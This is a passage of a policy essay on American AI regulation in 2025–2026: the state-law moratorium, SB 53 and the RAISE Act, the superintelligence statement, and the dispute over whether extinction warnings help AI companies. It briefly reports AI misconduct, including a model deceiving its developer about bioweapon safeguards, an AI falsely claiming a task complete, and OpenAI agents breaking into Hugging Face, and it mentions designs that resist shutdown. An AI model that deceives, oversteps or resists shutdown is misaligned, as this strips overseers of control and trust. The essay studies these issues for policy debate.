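The 99-1 vote was a clear defeat for Microsoft and Meta, which had made the moratorium a top priority, and for the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who had supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But some of the 99 senators might have supported preemption if it had been drafted differently. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning research group that opposed the moratorium, blamed its failure on the way Cruz had shaped it to fit the rules for budget bills.

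Marcus was the moratorium's most visible opponent among capability skeptics. Among safety advocates, Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, campaigned against it. So did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who often warns of catastrophic risk but also runs a company that state laws would regulate. He called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in an op-ed quoted in Gabriel Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*.

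The opponents seem to have worked in parallel. Marcus's co-signers were state politicians protecting their own laws, and none of them represented a group that campaigns on catastrophic risk. They didn't need a joint campaign, because people can agree to delete a provision for different reasons. A governor who cares about states' rights can side with a privacy advocate and someone who fears superintelligence. This kind of incompletely theorized agreement is among the easiest to reach, but it didn't give the opponents a common view of which AI laws the states should pass.

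### The defense bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, this time by seeking to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Reason (2025) reported in December that several House Republicans, including Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie, opposed the idea as federal overreach. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for it. A separate bill would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Blackburn and Josh Hawley both opposed it. The Institute for Law & AI expected preemption to remain a prominent issue even if this attempt failed, and a later bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed a three-year version.

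Meanwhile, the White House prepared to act without Congress. Marcus (2025), in *Mayday the White House is attempting to circumvent Congress*, urged his readers to resist. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order couldn't repeal state laws by itself, so states kept their laws unless they lost in court or gave in to pressure.

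By then, the argument was becoming more partisan. Vice President J.D. Vance said that federal preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Schneier (2025) saw this as a sign of creeping polarization and argued that both parties had good reasons to support state laws. The Republican opposition to preemption in Congress suggests he was right.

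### Slow progress as an argument against regulation

Sacks made a different argument in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many people thought it a smaller advance than they had been led to expect. He said the warnings had depended on a rapid takeoff, in which one company's AI would improve itself and leave every competitor behind. Instead, several companies had models of about the same quality, which he thought discredited the people he called doomers. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, also denied that AGI was imminent.

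Marcus had been saying for years that AI companies promised too much. That September, he wrote in the headline of a post on his newsletter, Marcus on AI, that scaling had not produced AGI or superintelligence, "let alone AI we could trust". His concern about trust explains how he could agree with Sacks about the technology and still oppose him about the law. If companies can't make their products trustworthy, people need protection from those products now, and the moratorium would have blocked that protection along with any rule about superintelligence.

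Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the inference for another reason. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) warned that people who moved toward their view after GPT-5's disappointing launch might not have understood it. Their thesis is about how slowly AI spreads, so one model's weakness or strength neither confirms nor refutes it.

The best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff also allowed more time than Sacks did. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI companies automate their own research and then build superintelligence. At publication, the median forecasts of Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors for AI that could do virtually everything people do were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, they had moved to 2030, 2033 and 2035. Sacks could fairly claim that recent evidence had pushed the forecasts back, but it had not shown that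 such AI would never be built. A delay of two to four years might equally be a reason to use the time to write rules.

The claim that progress was slow also held up poorly. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's results impressed even Marcus. A policy based on one disappointing release has to change after the next good one, and legislatures can't work that fast.

### Resilience instead of restricting access

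Narayanan and Kapoor had made a more durable argument against some kinds of regulation in "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They divided policies into nonproliferation, meant to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, and resilience, meant to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Licenses to build models, bans on releasing open models, and export controls on hardware are all forms of nonproliferation.

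They thought nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Criminals would ignore licensing rules, and governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to enforce them. They also thought nonproliferation would create new dangers. If thousands of products depend on a few approved models, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping a model secret is also badly prepared if somebody steals it.

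Resilience means preparing before the harm happens. Narayanan and Kapoor sorted the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI could weaken, such as the free press. The second builds knowledge and expertise through research funding, better technical staff in government and transparency rules for developers. The third includes early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders, such as software companies that use AI to find their own security flaws. They called the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expected the measures to help whether or not superintelligence ever came.

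The last group spreads AI and power over it more widely, for example through open models and competition among several regulators. They admitted that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, but still wanted governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course is hard with open models because a government can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, even if it forbids the next release.

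Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for several regulators is also a reason to oppose the moratorium, although their essay came out before it. Fifty states trying different rules are a fair example of what they had in mind, and Weinberg later defended the patchwork of state laws on much the same grounds.

Their argument about biological weapons is less convincing. They wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about such weapons is already online, and that the best defense is to control dangerous materials and equipment. But the experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 reported in June 2025 that evidence of AI helping novices with such weapons had grown since March. If so, a model may do more than repeat what a search engine finds, and controls on materials, though still worth having, would have to stop more people.

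An argument about legitimacy lay behind these practical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their experience, many scholars had opposed SB 1047 for this reason, since its justification did not persuade anyone who rejected its unstated premises. The principle is attractive but less neutral than it looks, because the people a dangerous release would harm haven't agreed to the developer's beliefs about its safety either.

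The essay therefore expresses doubt that compromise between the two camps can work. A licensing system half as strict as catastrophic-risk advocates want might concentrate power without containing a superintelligence. Both camps want transparency for their own reasons, so it requires no compromise. California was already drafting a bill that consisted almost entirely of transparency requirements.

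### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom's experts, led by Fei-Fei Li and two others, recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify" but endorsed no particular bill. Scott Wiener used their recommendations in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The transparency law requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but they don't need approval before releasing a model.

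According to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, the law requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions for trade secrets, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also protects employees who reveal critical risks or violations, and creates CalCompute, the public computing cluster that Economic Security California had liked in SB 1047.

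SB 53 kept SB 1047's requirements that developers disclose information, though it gave them more time to report than the earlier bill's 72 hours. It dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the ban on releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, the yearly independent audits, and the shutdown requirement. Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 imposed no new liability for harm caused by AI.

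Marcus had complained that the state could do little under SB 1047 until something terrible had happened, which was true of the bill's fines. SB 53 is stricter in this respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks the law's rules even if nobody gets hurt. But each company writes its own safety plan, and a modest plan is easy to follow. The law therefore depends heavily on journalists, researchers and customers reading the plans and embarrassing companies whose plans are poor.

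One of the reporting duties stems from the fear of losing control of AI. For example, if a model gives its developer false information during routine testing about whether its safeguards against bioweapons are working, and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell the state. Catastrophic-risk advocates and skeptics would both want to see that report. An advocate would read it as a warning of worse deception to come, while a skeptic might read it as proof that the company was selling something it could not control.

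New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which made it closer to SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the rest closer to SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an office in its financial regulator to oversee the largest developers. California and New York had now both passed transparency laws that did not let officials keep a model off the market.

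Skeptics did little to promote either law. Wiener's office published comments from eight supporters of SB 53, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about loss of control, but no well-known capability skeptic. There is little sign that Marcus campaigned for SB 53 as he had for SB 1047. Li contributed indirectly. She had attacked SB 1047 in *Fortune*, and a year later her group's recommendations provided the basis for SB 53. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended most of what SB 53 requires, though they don't appear to have endorsed the bill.

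### What two rival groups of forecasters agreed

The two camps came closer to a joint program that November, when Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. Their co-authors included Kokotajlo and two others who had worked on *AI 2027*. The article grew out of a July workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Arnold and Toner had written their list of shared measures the year before. Participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, then brought the co-authors together and wrote the first draft.

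Much of the agreement depends on separating today's AI from "strong AGI", which both groups define as systems that can learn, adapt, act on their own and cooperate at least as well as the best people. Until strong AGI exists, both expect AI to behave like a normal technology. If somebody builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, both expect the world to change radically, and Narayanan and Kapoor would conclude that their framework had failed.

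They also agreed that AI might soon beat experts on most existing benchmarks and still be unreliable at ordinary tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, an AI could not reliably book a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose an inconvenient departure but wouldn't buy a ticket to London by accident, whereas an AI might do that and then claim to have completed the task. This passage reads like Marcus's own criticism of AI, but people who forecast superintelligence signed it.

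Both groups say in the article that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not rely on its training as the last defense. The article argues that current AI should not autonomously control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. It says developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and at the end of training. It also calls for stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and more technical expertise in government.

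The last item is more surprising. *AI 2027* depends on an "intelligence explosion", a burst of rapid progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they expect a shortage of real-world data and other obstacles to slow it down. But they agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. A company that automates its research would have to tell the public what its systems could do and what had gone wrong with them. People who think the company is exaggerating its progress have as much reason to want this information as people who fear that progress.

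This program goes beyond SB 53, particularly on audits, but unlike Arnold and Toner's list, it does not mention liability. It also omits open models and licensing, the subjects on which "AI as Normal Technology" and the safety advocates differ most. The authors found common ground partly by leaving out subjects on which they disagreed.

Some of their disagreements are about evidence. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think certain benchmarks show how close companies are to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benchmarks measure the real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI by making language models bigger. They think a system would have to learn from use in the world, which would limit how fast it improved.

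The disagreement about control matters more for the law. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safeguards outside the model, such as restricted access and human supervision, to work even if alignment remains imperfect. Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept this for weaker systems but expect such safeguards to fail against increasingly superhuman ones. They might also be willing to let AI make important decisions someday, if it were rigorously proven safe. So the two groups could agree on an audit law and still disagree completely about how to respond to an alarming audit result.

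Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their guide that it was hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*. The joint article doesn't really contradict this, because neither group moved toward the other's theory. They found measures that both theories already supported, as Sunstein's method recommends. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the article did not require signatories to endorse a disputed forecast.

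### The October 2025 statement on superintelligence

Three weeks before the article appeared, Kokotajlo had signed a much stronger statement, a 30-word call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published on October 22. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supported building it. More than 1,000 experts and public figures had signed by the time The Decoder covered the statement in *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. The total soon passed 65,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

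Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed the superintelligence statement. Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. More surprisingly, conservative commentators such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, an Associated Press report carried by Castanet, described their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Trump's supporters while his White House was trying to reduce limits on AI.

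The clearest case of a skeptic who signed is Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate and economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists him among the signers. In 2024, he had estimated that AI would add less than 1 percent to American productivity over ten years. He is skeptical mainly about AI's economic effects, and he probably signed for economic reasons too. In July 2026, defending a different statement, he called the pursuit of AGI "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026), an objection that doesn't depend on expecting AGI soon.

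Krishnan publicly rejected the statement, describing it as a call to stop AI, and endorsed criticism of it by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently worked on AI at the White House. Ball thought only a global body with dangerous amounts of power could enforce such a prohibition. He also did not see how research could continue if a technology was banned until someone had shown it was safe.

Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), answered that many of the loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecasts a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time. This is a good reply to Krishnan, but it assumes that officials could tell which projects might lead to superintelligence. If they set the threshold too low, the ban would restrict ordinary research and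 burden skeptics to prevent a danger they thought imaginary.

The institute had deliberately left that line undefined. Its president, Max Tegmark, compared the statement to the campaign against child labor, whose supporters did not first agree on legal definitions of "child" and "labor". In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he added that legislators can settle the wording once there is enough political will. Kokotajlo agreed that the statement was "not an actual detailed policy proposal" and signed because he thought it was basically common sense. Stix and Maas had worried about agreements vague enough for anyone to sign. This statement specifies a prohibition but is vague about almost everything a government would need to enforce it.

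Marcus, LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor were not among the signers the institute advertised. That doesn't show that they refused, since tens of thousands of less prominent people signed, and none of the four seems to have published a reason for staying away. But Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier written that experts were unlikely ever to reach consensus about AI risks, which is a strong objection to the prohibition. If they are right, the first condition for lifting it will probably never be met, and the temporary ban will become permanent.

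The Future of Life Institute kept looking for allies outside computer science. In February 2026, it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. The next month, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

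## The dispute over whether extinction warnings help AI companies

In March 2026, Gary Marcus accused catastrophic-risk advocates of helping the companies they wanted to restrain. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he wrote that "doomers" who kept announcing the arrival of AGI had meant to slow AI down but had "only accelerated it". He had drafted a similar essay the previous summer and regretted not publishing it.

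An essay by Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, prompted Marcus to speak up. The essay was about a fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and it compared Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, to a six-year-old riding past a McDonald's after seeing a Happy Meal advertisement in every commercial break. In the passages that *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes, Mock argues that advocates had spent years telling Washington that control of AI meant control of the future, and that it was easy to see how an impulsive official would respond.

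Critics argue that warning of imminent AGI makes ordinary products seem enormously powerful. In their view, this brings the companies money and makes governments want the technology, so countries race to get it first. They say the warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as cybercrime, misinformation and pornographic deepfakes. Marcus also feared that after too many false alarms, nobody would listen when AGI did arrive. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

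A reader commenting on Marcus's essay called this criti-hype, a term coined by Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology. Some critics had already found the same fault in the pause letter. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg pitches to Meta's investors, meaning technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds repeats that pitch.

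Marcus's charge is narrower than Mock's, which covers anyone who calls AI the hinge of history. Marcus objects mainly to the claim that AGI is two or three years away, so his criticism largely doesn't apply to someone who warns of catastrophe without giving a date. He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety even if AGI is 10 or 20 years away. By either standard, Marcus probably added a little to the hype himself when he signed the 2023 pause letter, which referred to "powerful digital minds".

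### Publicity and investment

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that warnings make AI seem powerful. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found that Americans who had just read headlines about AI threatening human survival rated it as more capable of causing such a disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect is modest, and people can believe that AI is dangerous without believing that it is useful for ordinary work.

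Some commentators think extinction warnings help AI companies sell their technology. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's view that Sam Altman makes a very good sales pitch when he calls his technology so powerful that it might end the world. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, called such talk "doom trolling" and thought it indefensible. He argued that if the companies believe their warnings, they should be using every resource they have to stop the other laboratories, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few stockholders.

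In late September 2026, reporters obtained a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock offering, which warned of "existential risks to humanity". In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the columnist Michael Hiltzik suggested that Anthropic may have thought it prudent to mention a fear its chief executive had already expressed in public, may have been "doom-bragging", or may have wanted to distract investors from an operating loss of more than $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion. Hiltzik had no evidence to choose among these motives, and the first is enough to explain the warning. American companies routinely list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, so that shareholders can't later sue them for hiding one.

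The evidence that warnings brought in money is weaker still. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting boom made more people afraid. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer, but the timing supports this explanation because ChatGPT came out about four months before the pause letter.

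This explanation leaves out where ChatGPT came from. In February 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Mock traces Anthropic to two communities that also worried about AI early: the rationalists, who try to improve their own reasoning, and the effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible. Fear of AI seems to have helped motivate the people who started two of the leading companies. This is a better argument that the warnings backfired than anything about recent headlines, although nobody can tell whether others would have built similar products a little later.

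The companies also advertise AI's power without mentioning extinction. Platformer points to two optimistic essays by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace". An investor can read in any of them that AI will transform the world. Marcus himself says that the companies grew rich on a promise to create AGI, and they made that promise themselves. Outside warnings may have made it more credible, but nobody has measured how much.

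### The Pentagon and the race with China

The dispute behind Mock's essay began with a July 2025 contract in which Anthropic agreed to let the Pentagon use its Claude model for military work, but not for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. According to the Oman Observer's *The future we feared is already here*, the Pentagon came to see these limits as a company's demand for operational control over the military. Talks collapsed over whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyze commercial data about Americans in bulk. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Hegseth demanded unrestricted use in February 2026, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon turned to OpenAI.

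Marcus suggested that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". He was right to hedge, because he cites no official who was influenced by warnings about AGI, and a military that dislikes a supplier's restrictions has an ordinary reason to fight them. Marcus also claimed that governments wanted AI so badly that they had "taken it by force", but in this case the government dropped Claude and found another vendor. Still, a contract dispute doesn't fully explain what happened, because the Pentagon could have canceled the contract but instead declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. That decision may have reflected an inflated idea of Claude's worth, or it may have been punishment.

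Trump's remarks show how officials can accept that AI is powerful while dismissing warnings about its danger. Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) reports that he called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" and also told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Mock could fairly say that this is the advocates' message with the danger removed. But AI companies and people worried about China have also been saying this for years, so the resemblance doesn't establish where Trump got it.

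*AI Doomer Doublethink*, by Internet of Bugs, explains how fear could speed up a race. If nobody can stop all research on superintelligence, the argument goes, the only hope is for "our side" to build it first, and anyone who slows American companies down is helping the enemy. The Future of Life Institute drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear and asked everyone to stop. Which conclusion a listener accepts depends largely on whether they expect other countries to honor an agreement.

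Unlike the claim about investors, this one does not depend on AI being overrated, because rivals would have even more reason to race if superintelligence really were close. Mock's complaint that nearly all the advocates' forecasts had been wrong looked weaker by September, after GPT-6 Astra's results.

The best evidence that fear of AI helps drive the race to build it comes from people who know the companies. Karpf thinks each of the leading executives has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his own company building superintelligence first, and certainly before China does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Newport wrote in an essay on the incident that the more he talked to sources connected to the laboratories, the more he attributed the laboratories' irresponsible behavior to sincere belief in futurist ideas. This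 evidence is testimony, and Newport allows that commercial pressure may also have played a part, but it suggests that believing one's own warnings can make a developer more reckless.

### Attention to present harms

Researchers have tested the claim about distraction better than any other part of the charge. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 people each from Britain and the United States, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results.

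A control group saw no headlines. The other participants saw five, each with a short opening text, about AI's threat to human existence, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines.

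| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In Hoes and Gilardi's studies, people who read about extinction became more worried about it and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could do immediate harm. In the third study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

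Only the 0.42-point drop in Study 2 favors the critics. After the correction, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so it is hard to dismiss outright. But the larger third study found no such drop. The paper's title makes a somewhat stronger claim than its text, which describes the effects on immediate harms as mixed. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

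No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments, though the preliminary studies from 2023 that Häggström cited suggest the same conclusion. Others have made contrary arguments, but apparently no experiment has produced contrary results. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, describes work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make its documented harms less visible. The review concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

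Voters can worry about two dangers at once, but legislative committees have limited time for hearings and foundations have limited money for grants. *Big bang, low bar*, which defends taking extinction seriously, notes that by late 2023 the subject had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Swoboda and colleagues point out, however, that President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. Mock cites SB 1047 as an example of putting theoretical harms ahead of present ones. That is a fair description of the bill, but Newsom signed several narrower AI bills around the same time. Nobody can show what governments would have done without the extinction warnings.

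Swoboda and colleagues concede that there are some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about today's systems, but it may do nothing to reduce the risk from a superintelligence.

Hiltzik thinks the warnings distract from job losses and the environmental damage done by data centers. He complains that almost every news site and cable show has picked up the story, a claim about media coverage that the survey experiments couldn't test. He is more persuasive when he argues that the story obscures who is responsible. He notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and talk of systems "going rogue" makes that decision easy to forget. His grimmest example is the American bombing of a primary school in Iran, which killed as many as 180 people and in which, he says, the military had relied on AI to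 identify the target. If so, that is the kind of harm Marcus had in mind when he warned about governments using unreliable systems in war.

Hiltzik says that everything an AI system does comes down to human activity. Swoboda and colleagues had already answered a similar argument. They say that if every harm from a technology counts as a human failing, the claim is trivially true and doesn't help anyone identify which failings to prevent. Hiltzik also says flatly that AI won't wipe out humanity, which goes a little further than the RAND Corporation researchers he relies on. They thought that anyone trying to cause extinction would face great obstacles, but acknowledged that it "cannot be ruled out".

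### Sincere insiders and useful warnings

Hiltzik and Karpf were responding to two Anthropic researchers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent.

Karpf, who studies political communication, thinks these insiders are sincere, not cynical, but he doesn't consider their sincerity a reason for anyone else to believe them. Many of them belong to the rationalist community, where careers, fortunes and romances depend on a shared set of ideas, and in his opinion they have talked one another into extreme conclusions. He adds that each new warning still produces marketing hype, whatever the speaker intended.

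This is an improvement on the usual form of the charge, which assumes bad faith. Catastrophic-risk advocates can defend themselves with a similar distinction, since a warning can be both useful to a company and true. A critic has to address a warning's content to show that it is false. El Louadi (2025) at least does this in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, examining each link in the argument from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment. Karpf's remarks about rationalists are a good reason to want evidence from outside their circle, but they don't apply to Hinton, who came to his fears after decades of academic and industrial research on neural networks.

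The advocates also reply that AI companies have paid lobbyists to fight the rules that follow from the warnings. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and Microsoft and Meta pushed for the 2025 moratorium on state laws. Swoboda and colleagues argue that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. They also mention a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Most leaders of the biggest technology companies have never warned that AI could cause human extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up".

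*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records the suspicion that companies call for rules on extreme future systems to escape rules on lesser ones. A company could also benefit from vague alarm and then fight any bill specific enough to bind it. This fits OpenAI's record fairly well, since Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023 and his company opposed SB 1047 the next year. It doesn't fit Meta's record, because Zuckerberg had dismissed fear of an AI takeover as hysterical long before. In either case, the company is at fault, not the outside campaigners who wanted the bill to pass.

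Karpf overlooks those campaigners when he says that rationalists want the industry to regulate itself. He makes a stronger point when he asks which government would do the regulating. He expects nothing sensible from the Trump administration and would rather slow the industry through local fights over data centers. He also expects a financial crash to weaken the industry further. He thinks letters that ask companies to slow down voluntarily are unenforceable.

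### What the quarrel does to joint campaigns

People who dislike extinction warnings often want much the same laws as the people who issue them. Marcus wrote in the own-goal essay that he was "fully with the doomers in wanting to prepare for the future", if they started from a realistic view of the present. A writer at Talking Points Memo called predictions of extinction "a big distraction", but compared the AI race to handing the Manhattan Project to private companies with a trillion-dollar prize and no safety rules, and concluded that the country clearly needed oversight. After attacking the warnings, Hiltzik wrote *Of course the government should regulate AI* for the Los Angeles Times, quoting Marcus approvingly and arguing for enforcing product liability and other existing laws. Even Doctorow, who considers worry about intelligent machines a distraction at best and a cynical marketing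 ploy at worst, offered the people who worry a bargain in *A Pascal’s Wager for AI Doomers* (2026).

The message still matters, because it affects whom officials listen to. An engineer who quits a laboratory and says its product may kill everyone makes a better news story than a professor who says chatbots make too many mistakes. Fortune (2026) judged that neither Hinton's departure from Google nor Ilya Sutskever's from OpenAI had quite the effect of Coxon's, which suggests that the public has not yet tired of false alarms in the way Marcus feared. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the AI industry has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. If legislators hear mainly from insiders, they are likely to write rules for the largest models, as California's did in SB 1047, and leave out much of the everyday harm that skeptics care about.

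Skeptics who join a campaign based on extinction warnings publicly endorse a message they think is wrong, which Bender refused to do in 2023. Karpf recommends citing the insiders' alarm as another argument against new data centers, but not relying on the insiders as allies.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to campaign on AI, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that concern rises when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Skeptics should like this conclusion, and a joint campaign could lead with the nearer harms and probably lose little public support. The risk for safety advocates is that a law passed because voters are worried about jobs and chatbots may contain nothing about losing control of AI, unless somebody insists on it when the bill is drafted.

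## Agreement on regulation and division over a ban after the AI incidents of 2026

Early in 2026, the Future of Life Institute tried to campaign on both near and distant harms. It persuaded church leaders, trade unionists, conservatives and progressives to agree on a list of principles, the Pro-Human Declaration. That summer, AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers, and calls for regulation grew. In September, two members of Congress proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Marcus opposed the ban, although he agreed with the declaration's organizers on many other issues.

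### The Pro-Human Declaration

The coalition wrote the declaration at several workshops and met in New Orleans in late January to ratify it, according to *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). More than 40 organizations endorsed the declaration. Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that the organizers deliberately left out industry leaders such as Sam Altman and Elon Musk and invited unions, religious groups and other civil-society organizations.

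About 90 people came to New Orleans without knowing who else would be there, according to The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026). That article is an AI-generated retelling of a report in The Verge, and it gets the year of the meeting wrong, so its details aren't very reliable. But it raises the fair objection that a secret meeting is an awkward start for a movement whose members complain that a few companies make decisions about AI behind closed doors. The institute partly answered this by publishing the text in March and inviting the public to sign. By September, more than 1 million people had signed, according to Scripps News.

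The supporting organizations include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that had backed SB 1047. The individual supporters include Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hardin does not name Marcus among the endorsers. The most surprising endorser is Meredith Whittaker, who once dismissed existential risk from AI as a ghost story.

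Whittaker did not have to change her mind to sign the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), since signers only "agree with the spirit" of its principles. The preamble, which describes a "race to replace" people in their jobs and relationships, carries only the institute's name. The 2023 pause letter did not separate the institute's own statements from what signers endorsed, so the declaration was easier to sign for people who disliked the institute's view of the future.

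The declaration has 33 principles. One repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence from the October 2025 statement. Others would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that let AI copy itself, improve itself without people, or resist shutdown.

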